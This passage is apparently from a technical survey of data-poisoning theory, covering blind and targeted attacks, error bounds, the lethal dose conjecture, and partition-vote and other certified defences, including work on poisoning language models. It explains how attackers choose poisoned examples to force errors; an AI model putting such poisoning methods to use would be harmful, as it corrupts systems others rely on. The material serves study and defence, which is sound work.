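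Below one half, Beatson and colleagues consider a mimic attack, in which the fakes come from the same family as the genuine data. If F₂ imitates the genuine distribution F₁ and vice versa, the difference between the two mixtures is

$$P_1-P_2=(1-2\eta)\,(F_1-F_2)$$

To tell a coin with bias 0.45 from one with bias 0.55, the learner needs about 1.6 times as many tosses when 10% are mimicry as when none are, and 25 times as many when 40% are. If these are the only two possible coins, the learner can still make its chance of error as small as it likes at either rate by collecting enough tosses.

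In *Blind Attacks on Machine Learners* (2016), Beatson and colleagues give the effective sample size as (1 − 2η)²n/η, where η is the fraction of the data that is fake. A NIPS referee noticed that with 10% fakes this equals 6.4n, which would mean that poisoning improved the data. The formula is only an upper limit on the information that remains, and it is loose when η is small. The published version claims a reduction only when η is at least 25%.

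For a mean between −1 and 1, with a mean square of at most 1, they give the blind learner a squared error of order

$$\frac{1}{2(1-2\eta)}\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{n}}$$

which tends to zero as n grows. The same attack in fact leaves a floor. Let η be 10%. In one case, the genuine value is 1 with probability 1/9 and otherwise 0, and all the fakes are −1. In the other case, all the signs are reversed. Either way, 10% of the records are 1, 10% are −1 and 80% are 0, as with the trader's hidden gains and losses in the previous section. The true means are 1/9 and −1/9, so every learner has an expected squared error of at least 1/81, or about 0.012, in one of the cases. At a million observations, the formula gives about 0.0002, ignoring constants. The fakes are permitted, because a distribution that always gives 1 or always gives −1 belongs to the family.

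Restricting the fakes to a narrower family of distributions can remove the floor. Suppose η = 5%, the genuine data follow a Gaussian with unit variance, and the learner knows that the fakes also follow a single Gaussian with unit variance. With enough data, the learner can find both centres, and the one with 95% of the weight is genuine. If the fakes may follow any distribution, the floor is again 0.066.

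Beatson and colleagues define a blind learner's risk as the worst case over the true distribution and the distribution of the fake data together. This includes combinations that an attacker who doesn't know the true distribution could choose only by luck. If the fake data may follow any distribution, the risk is the same as under Huber contamination, where the attacker knows the true distribution.

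An attacker who knows nothing can still force part of the minimum error by choosing at random. In the survey, suppose the attacker tosses a fair coin once to decide whether every fake answer is "yes" or every one is "no". Whichever of the two genuine shares is true, the fakes have an even chance of producing the ambiguous record. Averaged over the coin toss, every learner then has an expected error of at least 6.25 percentage points for one of the two shares, half of what an attacker who knew the truth could force. Knowing that the attacker tossed a coin does not help the learner, because the ambiguous record does not show how the coin landed.

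## Attacks aimed at a single test point

A loan applicant who can tamper with a bank's training data only needs the bank's classifier to approve one application. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) gives this example, along with a marketing campaign that wants a language model to praise one product. Unlike the blind attacker of the previous section, who knew very little, this attacker knows the training data, the truth and the exact input on which the learner should fail. The attacker can therefore force an error that grows with the VC dimension d, whereas the lower bounds on error under untargeted attacks on classifiers depend only on η.

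### The order of play

The game has four steps:

1. The attacker picks a distribution of labelled examples.
2. A training sample of n examples and one test example come independently from that distribution.
3. The attacker sees the whole sample and the test example, including its label, and replaces up to ηn of the training examples.
4. The learner trains on the result and predicts the label of the test input, without knowing which input the attacker had in mind.

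For a learner without randomness, the error in this game is

$$\Pr_{S,\,(x,y)}\big[\text{some } S' \text{ within } \eta n \text{ replacements of } S \text{ makes the learner mislabel } x\big]$$

With 10,000 examples and η = 1%, the attacker can replace up to 100 examples to cause an error on one test input. For a different test input, the attacker would start again from the clean sample and could again replace 100. An error of 10% therefore means that one test input in ten would be misclassified if an attacker had targeted it, not that any one poisoned training set makes the classifier wrong on 10% of inputs. A classifier can score perfectly on ordinary test data and still do badly on this measure if many of its correct answers each depend on only a few training examples.

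### Rare inputs and the rate dη

In the realizable setting, where some classifier in the class is perfect, Hanneke and colleagues prove that the best achievable error is of order dη. The lower bound uses d inputs that the class can label in every possible way. One is common, and each of the other d − 1 has probability η/2. Each true label is set by an independent fair coin toss, so knowing one input's label doesn't help predict another's.

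The test input is one of the rare ones with probability (d − 1)η/2. A rare input has ηn/2 copies in the sample on average, so by Markov's inequality it has at most ηn copies at least half of the time. When that happens, the attacker can erase it by replacing every copy with a copy of the common input. Nothing in the sample then bears on the missing label, and any learner gets it wrong half of the time. The error is therefore at least

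$$\frac{(d-1)\,\eta}{2}\times\frac12\times\frac12=\frac{(d-1)\,\eta}{8}$$

Hanneke and colleagues have the attacker relabel the copies instead of erasing them, and their proof gives dη/32, up to a ceiling of 1%.

In a large sample the attacker can do better. Suppose each rare input has a probability just under 2η, and the attacker makes half of the target's copies positive and half negative, as in the attack with nasty noise. The poisoned sample then looks the same whichever label is correct. Rare inputs make up almost 2(d − 1)η of the test data, and the learner is wrong on half of them, so its error is about (d − 1)η. With d = 10 and η = 1%, that is 9%. An untargeted attacker with the same budget can force an error of only 2%, because its changes must work for all test inputs at once.

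The dependence on d matters most for rich classes. Linear classifiers over 1,000 features have d = 1,001, so one poisoned example in 10,000 makes dη about 10%. But the limit applies to the worst distribution, in which the learner has to learn each rare input separately. If similar inputs tend to have the same label, the attacker also has to overcome the evidence from neighbouring inputs.

Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, worked out one such case, in which inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions and a flat boundary through the centre separates positive from negative. If the learner must return a boundary of this kind, the attacker needs to control a share of order 1/√d of the data, compared with 1/d in the worst case. For 10,000 dimensions, ignoring constants, that is 1% instead of 0.01%. A typical point on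 the sphere lies about 1/√d from the boundary, so tilting the boundary by about that angle moves the point to the other side. The tilt changes the labels on a share of order 1/√d of the sphere, and the attacker has to falsify the examples there.

### A learner that matches the rate

To reach an error of order dη, Hanneke and colleagues split the sample into about 7ηn groups of 1/(7η) examples each, train a classifier on each group and take a majority vote. The attacker can change only ηn examples, so at most a sixth of the groups contain a changed one, allowing for rounding. On k clean examples, the learning rule used in each group has an average error of at most d/(k + 1), which is at most 7dη here. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a sixth or more of the clean classifiers are wrong about the test input is at most 6 × 7dη, or 42dη. Otherwise, fewer than a third of the votes are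 wrong even after the attack, so the majority is right.

More data adds groups without making them larger, so the guarantee doesn't improve. Larger groups would produce better classifiers, but there would be fewer groups, so the attacker could spoil a larger share of them.

With d = 10 and η = 1%, the bound of 42dη is 420%, which guarantees nothing. At η = 0.1% it is 42%. Some of the bound's size comes from a loose proof. A majority vote fails only when at least half of the votes are wrong, so using four groups for every poisoned example lowers the bound to 16dη in a large sample, or 16% at η = 0.1%. The lower bound at that rate is 0.9%. Hanneke and colleagues list finding the right constant as an open problem. Until someone finds it, dη is more useful for showing how the error changes with d and η than for predicting the error of a particular system.

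The voting learner is deterministic, so an attacker gains nothing from watching it run. However, its output may lie outside the original class, since a vote among classifiers with flat boundaries can produce a jagged boundary. For linear classifiers, Hanneke and colleagues also give a learner that returns a single linear classifier, but the guarantee weakens to order d³η. They don't know whether this loss is necessary.

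### A poisoned fraction that shrinks

In an earlier paper, Gao and colleagues showed that every class learnable from clean data remains learnable in the realizable setting if the attacker's budget grows more slowly than the sample, for example as √n. If the attacker can replace b of the n examples, the learner can train on only √(n/b) examples picked at random. With 100 million examples and 10,000 replacements, it trains on 100 examples, and the probability that any of them is poisoned is at most 1%. As n grows, the subsample grows too and the risk of including a poisoned example falls. The method leaves most of the data unused, and it works only if the attacker cannot predict which examples the learner will pick. Gao and colleagues use a majority vote over groups against an attacker who can predict this.

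The rate dη is consistent with this result because it tends to zero with η when d is fixed. Gao and colleagues also report that an attacker who can poison a fixed fraction of the sample can drive the error to 100%. The later upper bound implies that this can happen only in classes whose dimension is at least of order 1/η. In practice, η shrinks as the data set grows if the attacker can plant only a fixed number of records, such as 500, but stays constant if the attacker runs a fixed share of the sources, such as 1%.

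Gao and colleagues also attacked nearest-neighbour classifiers, logistic regression and two kinds of neural network on real data. Methods with higher accuracy on clean data could be more vulnerable to targeted poisoning, and two common regularization methods, dropout on the inputs and a penalty on large weights, did not help. They suggest that models which fit their training data closely are easier to attack at a single input. This agrees with the role of d in the theory, but the four methods differ in many ways besides richness, so the comparison cannot isolate its effect.

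### The poisoned coin

In the agnostic setting, even the best classifier makes mistakes, and the attacker can exploit the learner's uncertainty about which classifier is best. Hanneke and colleagues reduced the problem to a game with one coin. The learner sees a record of n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p, and must predict one more toss. If the record is long and clean, the learner predicts the more common side and is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p). The excess error is any error probability above that.

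The attacker sees the test toss before editing the record. If the toss was heads, the attacker lowers the recorded share of heads, and if it was tails, the attacker raises it. Let F(p) be the probability that the learner predicts heads when its record comes from a coin with bias p. By changing a share η of the tosses, the attacker can make the record look as if the bias were p − η or p + η. For a fair coin, the learner's error is then

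$$\tfrac12\big[1-F(\tfrac12-\eta)\big]+\tfrac12\,F(\tfrac12+\eta)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\big[F(\tfrac12+\eta)-F(\tfrac12-\eta)\big]$$

so the excess is half the amount by which F rises between the two forged records. For other biases, the excess is at least half of that rise.

F should therefore rise slowly to resist the attack, but quickly to predict well from clean data. Suppose η is 1%. When the coin has a bias of 0.6, predicting tails instead of heads adds 20 percentage points to the error, so F should be close to 1 there, and close to 0 at 0.4. The range from 0.4 to 0.6 contains ten intervals of width 0.02. If F rises by r over the whole range, it rises by at least r/10 over one of the intervals, and a coin whose bias lies in the middle of that interval gives an excess of at least r/20. If r is less than 1, the excess at 0.4 or 0.6 is at least (1 − r)/10 even without an attack. The larger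 of these two bounds is smallest at r = 2/3, where both are 3.3 points, so no learner can guarantee a smaller excess than that.

*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* uses this argument to show that the excess is of order √η in general. F must rise over a range of width about √η. That range contains about 1/√η intervals of width η, so F rises by about √η over at least one of them.

A simple learner comes close to this limit. With η = 1% and a long record, it predicts heads with a probability that rises linearly from 0, when 36% of recorded tosses are heads, to 1, when 64% are. The attack can add at most 3.6 percentage points to its error, and the randomness of its predictions near the middle adds at most another 3.5. The paper describes another learner whose probability rises gradually. It picks about 1/η tosses at random, here 100, and predicts the more common side. On average only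 one of the 100 is poisoned, and one toss rarely changes the majority.

### Why deterministic learners fail

A learner without randomness has to switch abruptly from one prediction to the other. For example, a learner might always predict whichever side of a coin came up more often in a record of a million fair tosses. The number of heads is above 501,000 only about 2% of the time, and below 499,000 equally rarely. An attacker who changes about 0.1% of the tosses can therefore nearly always decide which side is more common, and chooses the one that makes the prediction wrong. The learner's error is about 98%, and it approaches 100% if the attacker can change slightly more tosses, although the best possible error is 50%.

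Hanneke and colleagues prove that every deterministic learner has such a weak point. A sensible rule for predicting a coin toss predicts tails when the record shows only tails and heads when it shows only heads. The probability that it predicts heads varies continuously with p, the coin's probability of heads, so for some p it is exactly one half. At that bias, almost every record of n tosses is within order √n changes of one that leads to the opposite prediction. For a million tosses, about 3,800 changes, or 0.38%, are enough to make the learner's prediction wrong in all but about two cases in a million. The best possible error is never above 50%, so an error close to 100% is at least about twice the best possible.

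The result is most discouraging when the labels are close to random. Hanneke and colleagues also construct a deterministic learner whose error is at most a constant multiple of the best classifier's error, plus a term of order dη. If the best classifier is wrong 1% of the time, a constant of 3 would still give a useful bound. They show that the constant must be at least 2 but don't determine its value.

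### Random bits that the attacker can see

Gao and colleagues distinguish between attackers who know only a learner's algorithm (private randomness) and attackers who also see the random bits it will use (public randomness). Once the attacker knows the random bits, the learner behaves like a deterministic one, which suggests that the attack on deterministic learners should work again.

It does work against the learner that samples 100 tosses. With a million tosses and η = 1%, the attacker may change 10,000 of them, enough to overwrite all 100 that the learner will use. The learner with the gradual rise can avoid this by drawing a random cut-off between 36% and 64% and predicting heads when the recorded share is above it. Averaged over the cut-off, its predictions are the same as before. An attacker who sees the cut-off can exploit it only if it lies within one percentage point of the true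 share, in the direction the attacker wants to push the record. The probability of that is at most about 1 in 28 for each direction.

The attacker had to choose the coin before the learner drew the cut-off. If the attacker chose second, it could pick a coin whose bias is right next to the cut-off, and the learner would be as weak as any deterministic one.

*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* proves that this repair is always possible. Given any learner with a guarantee under private randomness, a new learner draws one number r uniformly between 0 and 1 and predicts 1 if r is at most the probability that the old learner would predict 1. If the attacker wants the prediction to be 0, the poisoned sample that makes the old learner least likely to predict 1 is the best choice for every r, so seeing r doesn't help the attacker. The defender can make the random seed public but must draw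 it independently of the population from which the data come.

### From one coin to d coins

A class of VC dimension d corresponds to d coins with separate biases. Each training or test example shows a toss of one coin chosen at random, so each coin accounts for about 1/d of the training examples. If the attacker uses the whole budget η on the target coin, a fraction dη of that coin's tosses can be false, and the argument for one coin suggests an excess of order √(dη).

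This reasoning has a gap, because the attacker must fix all the biases before knowing which coin will be the target, and the learner can use any pattern in them. For example, if all ten coins had the same bias, the nine that the attacker left alone would reveal the bias of the tenth. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* closes the gap by drawing each bias independently from the same distribution, so that the other coins give no information about the target. Half the time the bias takes one of two outer values, where a learner should be sure of its answer, and otherwise it takes one of a series of evenly spaced values in between. Any learner then has a large excess on average over the biases, so it has a large excess for at least one choice of biases.

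With d = 10 and η = 1%, the attacker controls about 10% of the target's tosses. Repeating the one-coin calculation with outer biases of 0.3 and 0.7 gives an excess of at least 11 percentage points in a large sample. The published bound, √(dη)/36, gives only 0.9 points because its constant isn't optimized.

For the matching learner, suppose first that the class contains M classifiers. The learner picks one at random, giving each a probability proportional to

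$$e^{-tL},\qquad t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln M}{\eta}}$$

where L is the share of training examples that the classifier gets wrong. Changing a share η of the examples changes each L by at most η, so no classifier's probability changes by more than a factor of e^(2tη). As a result, the attack can raise the probability of a wrong answer by at most 4√(η ln M). The price is that the learner sometimes picks a classifier that isn't the best, which adds at most √(η ln M) to its training error. With 1,000 classifiers and η = 0.01%, these amounts are 10.5 and 2.6 points. Researchers in differential privacy use the same rule, because they also need an output that hardly depends on any few records.

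For an infinite class, the learner first uses a small random subsample to draw up a finite list of representative classifiers. The subsample has about ½√(d/η) examples, few enough that it probably contains no poisoned ones. The final guarantee is an excess of at most

$$36\sqrt{d\eta}\;\ln\frac{e}{d\eta}$$

which matches the lower bound up to constants and the logarithm. This is a result about rates rather than a usable guarantee. The expression falls below 100% only when dη is less than about four in a million.

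A defender who cuts the poisoned fraction η by a factor of 100 divides dη by 100 but √(dη) only by 10. Ignoring constants, for a class with d = 10 and η = 0.1%, the error is on the order of 1% if some classifier in the class is perfect, and the excess error is on the order of 10% without that assumption.

### More data from the same source

Lower bounds in learning theory usually let the worst distribution change with the sample size, so they leave open the possibility that every fixed distribution becomes easy once the learner has enough data from it. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* rules this out by showing that, for every learner, there is a single distribution on which the attacker can force an excess error of order √(dη) at infinitely many sample sizes.

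The proof is short because the list of possible biases is finite and doesn't depend on n. For every sufficiently large n, at least one combination of biases on the list is bad for the learner. Since there are only finitely many combinations, at least one must be bad for infinitely many n. The learner may still do well at other sample sizes, and different learners may have different bad distributions. But no learner can guarantee that its excess error on a fixed population will eventually stay well below √(dη).

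### Amplifying a rare failure

Another line of work starts from one test input and asks how far an attacker can raise the error there. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) consider a deterministic learner that gets the input x wrong with probability q when nobody interferes. The probability is over the draw of n training examples, so q is the chance of an unlucky sample. They prove that an attacker can raise it to 1 − γ with at most

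$$\sqrt{n\,\ln\frac{1}{q\gamma}}$$

replacements. With a million examples, q = 1% and γ = 1%, this is about 3,035 replacements, or 0.3% of the data, and the probability of error at x rises from 1% to 99%. All the replacements have correct labels. The attacker only exchanges an ordinary sample for one of the unlucky samples that could have arisen by chance, so checking every label would reveal nothing.

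The proof relies on concentration of measure, which means that a quantity that depends only a little on each of many independent draws tends to stay close to its average. The proof assigns each possible sample a count, the smallest number of replacements that would make the learner fail at x. Replacing one example changes this count by at most 1, so by a standard inequality the count rarely strays from its average by much more than √n. Since the count is zero with probability q, its average cannot be far above zero. In the example, the average is at most about 1,517, and in 99% of samples the count is at most about 1,517 above its average.

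The attacker has to see the whole sample before choosing what to replace. In earlier attacks, known as p-tampering, the attacker also uses correct labels and alters about a fraction p of the examples, but decides on each one without seeing those that follow. Mahloujifar and colleagues report that these attacks raise the error only by an amount of order p. If p is 1%, an initial error of 10% would rise to about 11%, ignoring constants.

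The amplification theorem concerns one input with a given q, and as Hanneke and colleagues point out, it doesn't establish what fraction of inputs are vulnerable. If a learner's clean error is 0.001%, at most one test input in 1,000 can have an initial error of 1% or more. Almost certain failure on one input after about √n changes is therefore compatible with the result for the voting learner, whose error stays of order dη even when the attacker can make ηn changes, which is far more than √n in a large sample.

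Inputs with a much smaller q are also at risk, because the formula depends only on the logarithm of q. An attacker who can replace ηn examples can usually succeed wherever q is above roughly e^(−η²n), which for a million examples and η = 1% is e^(−100), or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The voting learner's guarantee therefore implies that q is below roughly this value for all but a share of order dη of the inputs. Its many classifiers learn from separate examples, so on a typical input, tens of thousands of them would have to err at once for the majority to be wrong on clean data.

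## Does tolerance grow with data efficiency? The lethal dose conjecture

The dη rate describes the worst distribution for a class of classifiers, but a defender usually has one particular task and can measure how many examples it takes to learn. Suppose the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to predict a given input correctly. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that no defence with N training examples can then tolerate more than on the order of N/n insertions and removals. With N = 50,000 and n = 500, that limit is on the order of 100 examples, or 0.2% of the data.

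The intuition comes from sampling. If 100 of the 50,000 examples are poisoned, a random sample of 500, just enough to learn the task, contains one poisoned example on average, so it can no longer be relied on to be clean. If 50 examples were enough, it would take 1,000 poisoned ones to create the same problem.

The conjecture applies to each input separately because some inputs are harder than others. A handwritten 1, for example, is usually easier to recognise than an 8, so it should take more poison to make a learner misread the 1.

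### The formal statement

Let x₀ be the input, y₀ its most likely label and K the number of possible labels. The number n is the size of the smallest clean training set from which some plausible learner predicts y₀ with at least a fixed probability, such as 90%. The conjecture is that for every N and every plausible learner f, there is an attack T on the clean training set D such that

$$\Pr\big[f_{T(D)}(x_0)=y_0\big]\le\frac1K,\qquad \mathbb{E}\,\big|T(D)\,\triangle\,D\big|\le C\,\frac{N}{n}$$

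The first inequality means that the learner does no better than random guessing on x₀. The second limits the average number of insertions and removals, where C is a constant. Altering an example counts as one removal and one insertion. The attacker knows the distribution of the clean data.

The conjecture covers only "plausible" learners and would be false without that restriction. A learner that ignores its data and always answers "cat" classifies a picture of a cat correctly without any training examples, and no poison can change its answer. Wang and colleagues exclude such learners with a symmetry condition. Swapping the labels "cat" and "dog" throughout the training set must also swap a plausible learner's probabilities of giving those two answers.

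The condition depends on the task, and Wang and colleagues choose it separately for each example. The conjecture therefore has no definite meaning for a task such as photo recognition until someone specifies which learners count as plausible. A learner with correct prior knowledge about the labels may fall outside the plausible set and tolerate more poison.

### Two tasks with matching limits

In the task that Wang and colleagues call bijection uncovering, a learner must match K inputs to K labels, with a different label for each input. This is like naming K groups of pictures that a perfect feature extractor has already sorted. With K = 100, a learner needs at least 80 clean examples to name a given group with 90% reliability, and about 230 are enough, since by then the group has probably appeared. The attacker swaps that group's label with another group's label throughout the training set.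 The result looks exactly like clean data from a different naming, so it misleads a plausible learner. The swap relabels 2/K of the data, which is 1,000 of 50,000 examples when K = 100. The number of clean examples needed, n, and the inverse of the poisoned share are both proportional to K, as the conjecture requires.

Instance memorization is the opposite extreme, because the label of one input gives no information about the label of any other. With 1,000 equally common inputs and ten labels, a learner needs about 2,200 clean examples to have a 90% chance of answering correctly for x₀. The attacker only has to delete every copy of x₀, or about 50 examples in a training set of 50,000. The ratio N/n is about 23, which is again of the same order as the number of deletions.

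The targeted-poisoning rates also fit this pattern. In the realizable setting, learning to error ε takes on the order of d/ε clean examples, and an attacker needs a poisoned fraction of order ε/d to force that error. In the agnostic setting, learning takes on the order of d/ε² clean examples, and the bound in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* gives a poisoned fraction of order ε²/d, up to a logarithmic factor. However, these theorems concern the worst distribution in a class, while the conjecture covers every input of every task.

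### Distinguishing two distributions

Wang and colleagues' more general argument starts from two possible distributions of the data, U and V, that call for different answers on x₀. A learner that answers correctly in both cases has in effect told them apart. If draws from U and V are paired to match as often as possible, n pairs include a difference with probability at most n·TV(U, V). If the learner's behaviour is to change with probability at least τ, then

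$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\tau}{\mathrm{TV}(U,V)}$$

An attacker who replaces each draw from U with its partner from V alters N·TV(U, V) examples on average. If n is close to its lower bound, the attack alters about N/n examples.

But n can be much larger than its lower bound. Suppose that x₀ has two possible labels and that the more likely one comes up 50.5% of the time. In the alternative distribution, the same label comes up 49.5% of the time, so the total variation distance is 0.01. The inequality only guarantees that n is at least about 80, but identifying the more common label with 90% reliability takes about 16,400 examples. With a million training examples, N/n is therefore about 61. Yet the more common label leads by an average of 10,000 votes in a majority vote over the million labels, and an attacker has to insert or remove about that many examples to erase the lead.

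Majority voting is a plausible learner because it treats both labels alike, so the constant C would have to be over 100 for this task. The closer the probability is to one half, the larger C must be. This rules out the most literal reading of the conjecture, in which a single constant holds for all tasks. Nobody appears to have published a general proof or refutation since 2022.

The same problem affects the third case that Wang and colleagues present as proved, in which each class is a Gaussian with an unknown centre and the correct label for x₀ is the class with the nearest centre. The attacker shifts the second-nearest Gaussian towards x₀ until it appears to be the nearest. If Δ is the total variation distance between the original and shifted Gaussians, the attack alters a share Δ/K of the data. Wang and colleagues prove that n is at least of order K/Δ, but to show that the attack alters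 at most on the order of N/n samples, they would have to prove the opposite bound, that n is at most of order K/Δ.

For ten classes and a point x₀ that is 0.1 standard deviations nearer to one centre than to the next, the attack alters about 200 of 50,000 examples. A learner needs about 3,300 clean examples to compare the two distances reliably, so N/n is about 15. In one dimension, a learner that compares the class medians withstands nearly 200 alterations. The number of alterations tolerated and N/n agree in scale only when the gap between the distances is not small. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) mentions only bijection uncovering and instance memorization as rigorously proven.

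For two known distributions, the number of examples n needed to tell them apart lies between the orders of 1/TV and 1/TV². A perfect forgery therefore requires between the orders of N/n and N/√n poisoned examples. It requires about N/n when the evidence consists of rare but decisive examples, such as the copies of x₀ in instance memorization, and about N/√n when the evidence consists of many weak clues, as with the nearly even labels.

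### Split, train, vote

The other half of the conjectured relation, that a defence can tolerate on the order of N/n changes, rests on the same idea as the voting learner that reaches the dη rate. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe a practical version in three steps:

1. Assign each training example to one of k parts with a hash function, which computes a number from the example's own content. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by k.
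2. Train a separate model on each part. Fix the order of the examples and the random seed, so that the same part always produces the same model.
3. Let the k models vote on each test input. If two classes tie, the one with the lower number wins.

An example's hash depends only on that example, so adding or removing one example never moves another to a different part. Such a change therefore affects at most one model and one vote.

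Suppose 100 models vote 80 to 20. Each vote the attacker changes narrows the gap by two, so after 29 insertions or removals the original class still leads by at least 51 to 49. A thirtieth can produce a tie, which the original class wins only if it has the lower class number. Altering an example can move it from one part to another and change two votes, so the guarantee covers 14 altered examples, or 15 if the original class wins ties. If the attacker can change only labels and the split ignores labels, each change affects only one part, and the guarantee covers 29 changes.

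The defence splits N training examples into N/n parts of n examples each and trains a model on each part. If the models' votes favour the right class by a constant margin, the defence tolerates half that margin times N/n changes. With 50,000 examples, parts of 500 and a margin of 60 percentage points, it tolerates about 30 changes, compared with the conjectured scale of N/n, which is 100 here.

A defender can compute the guarantee from the training data even if they are already poisoned. If the vote withstands 29 changes and the attacker made no more than 29, the clean data would have led to the same prediction. The prediction may still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs on which the vote is right and provably withstands an attack of a given size. As in targeted poisoning, the attacker can choose different poisoned examples for each test input, up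 to the same number each time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* argues that the conjecture therefore overestimates the effect of indiscriminate attacks, since a single set of poisoned examples may not be able to affect many test inputs at once.

This defence has several variants. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes a version that uses each part to train several models in a fixed pattern. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) lists bagging, which trains models on random subsets and gives guarantees that hold with high probability. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the method to graphs, whose nodes are not independent. The guarantee still holds if changing one node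 or edge can't move another to a different part.

### Certified accuracy on digits, photographs and traffic signs

Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and German traffic signs in 43 classes (GTSRB). The last column of the table below gives the attack size at which certified accuracy falls to 50%.

| Data set | Attacker may change | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Clean accuracy of the vote | Median certified attack |
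|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Anything | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | Anything | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | Anything | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Anything | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Labels only | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |
| GTSRB | Anything | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | Labels only | 400 | 83.6% | 95.8% | 176 |

On CIFAR-10, nine insertions or removals are 0.018% of the training set. Even this small guarantee comes with much lower accuracy. The vote has a clean accuracy of 70.2%, compared with about 94–95% for networks trained on all of CIFAR-10 in *SAGE* (2026), although Levine and Feizi's older type of network probably accounts for some of the difference. *SAGE* describes a data-cleaning method that finds more than 480 of 500 poisoned images and removes at most 2% of the training set. The method works against the attacks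 tested but gives no guarantee against others.

The rows for label changes show how much data efficiency matters. With 1,000 parts, each model gets only 50 labelled photographs. Models trained on those alone are 23.2% accurate, and fewer than half of the test images are certified at any attack size. If the attacker can change only labels, every model can use features learned from the whole unlabelled set, which raises accuracy to 75.8% with the same 50 labels. This improvement requires trusting every image, so it doesn't help against an attacker who can upload images.

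A specialised version does far better when the task is only to tell 1 from 7. Levine and Feizi report a clean accuracy of 95.5%, with every correct prediction certified against 5,952 label changes among 13,007 images. This task resembles bijection uncovering with two labels, where a few labelled examples are enough and the tolerance can approach half the data.

Wang and colleagues tested whether a more data-efficient learner strengthens the vote when the attacker can change anything. They trained the models with AutoAugment, which generates varied copies of each image by rules such as rotation and colour changes. These models matched the accuracy of the baseline models with half as much data on CIFAR-10 and between a quarter and a third as much on GTSRB. The baselines split the data into 50, 100 and 250 parts on CIFAR-10 and into 50 and 100 on GTSRB. Using more, smaller parts while keeping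 the models' accuracy the same roughly doubled the size of the tolerated attack on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on GTSRB.

Besides the change in augmentation, the new models trained for 600 or 1,000 passes over the data instead of 200, with smaller batches and a different learning rate, so the gain can't be attributed to augmentation alone. The experiment supports the practical advice to look for data-efficient learners, but it doesn't test whether some other kind of defence could exceed the order of N/n.

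Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an image by the training images most similar to it, seemed to be an exception. In tests by Jia and colleagues, they tolerated much more poison than the partition vote when low clean accuracy was acceptable. Wang and colleagues suspected that this advantage came from the hand-designed image features used to measure similarity. When they built a base learner from the same features and let it abstain on images without close neighbours, the partition vote was about as robust.

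### Is splitting necessary?

The vote's guarantee assumes that a single changed example can change a model's vote, which is often too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many label changes each model can withstand, then finds the fewest changes that would flip enough votes to alter the outcome. With 10 parts, counting votes could never certify more than five changes. This calculation certifies a median of 219 on CIFAR-10, compared with 173 when the same type of model trains on 1,000 parts. On MNIST, the certified number is 356 with 12 parts and only 82 with 1,200.

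They also certify a single model trained on all the data. With strong regularization, its prediction becomes a weighted vote of all the training labels, in which similar images count for more. The attacker's best strategy is to change the most influential labels first, so the exact number of changes needed to flip a prediction is easy to compute. On CIFAR-10, some predictions withstand up to 1,000 label changes, or 2% of the training set, while Levine and Feizi's 1,000-part vote can't certify more than 500. Like the majority vote over a million labels, this model benefits from using all the data together instead of splitting it.

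These results cover only label changes and are exact only for infinitely wide neural networks. Strong regularization can also reduce clean accuracy, although Mohgaonkar and colleagues call the accuracy of their models competitive. Levine and Feizi's vote reached a median of 392 in 2020 with 89% clean accuracy, so 219 is not a record. The comparison within one type of model is more informative, because it shows that splitting can lose robustness the model already had.

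Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, assume a limit on how far the attacker can alter each image. They train many models on small random samples and add noise to the images, which can hide small alterations. In telling 1 from 7, their certified accuracy stays above 45% when the attacker slightly alters 2% of the training images and the test image as well. An earlier method that adds noise to the full training set certifies almost nothing when the attacker alters more than 0.5% of the training images. But 45% is a modest guarantee on a two-class task, because a classifier that always answered "1" would be right about half the time and no attack could change its answer.

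The noise also lowers accuracy when there is no attack, and Rose and Oprea find that random samples without noise always do better in that case. The benefit of noise soon disappears if the attacker may alter an image more strongly. On MNIST, doubling the permitted alteration lowers the guarantee almost to the level for unlimited changes. The method requires training 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

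Differentially private training, another alternative to splitting, caps the influence of each example on every training step and adds noise. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) derives certificates for this method and compares them with a 100-part vote on CIFAR-10. It also treats the partition vote as a random choice among k models. R changes in the data can then shift the probability of any answer by at most R/k, a bound that combines easily with guarantees for noise on the test input. According to the paper, its guarantees can reduce accuracy, and certifying private training requires many trained models.

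Partition votes can stop actual attacks much larger than their certificates cover. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tests 20 language models that vote on each word fragment, after an attacker manipulates 10% of the examples of preferred answers used in training. In one test on a small model, the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single model and 1.5% of the time against the vote. Heise online's *Data Poison in LLMs* reports that a nearly constant number of poisoned documents can compromise a language model, so more training data may offer little protection without such a defence.

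## Backdoors: planting them with few examples and detecting them

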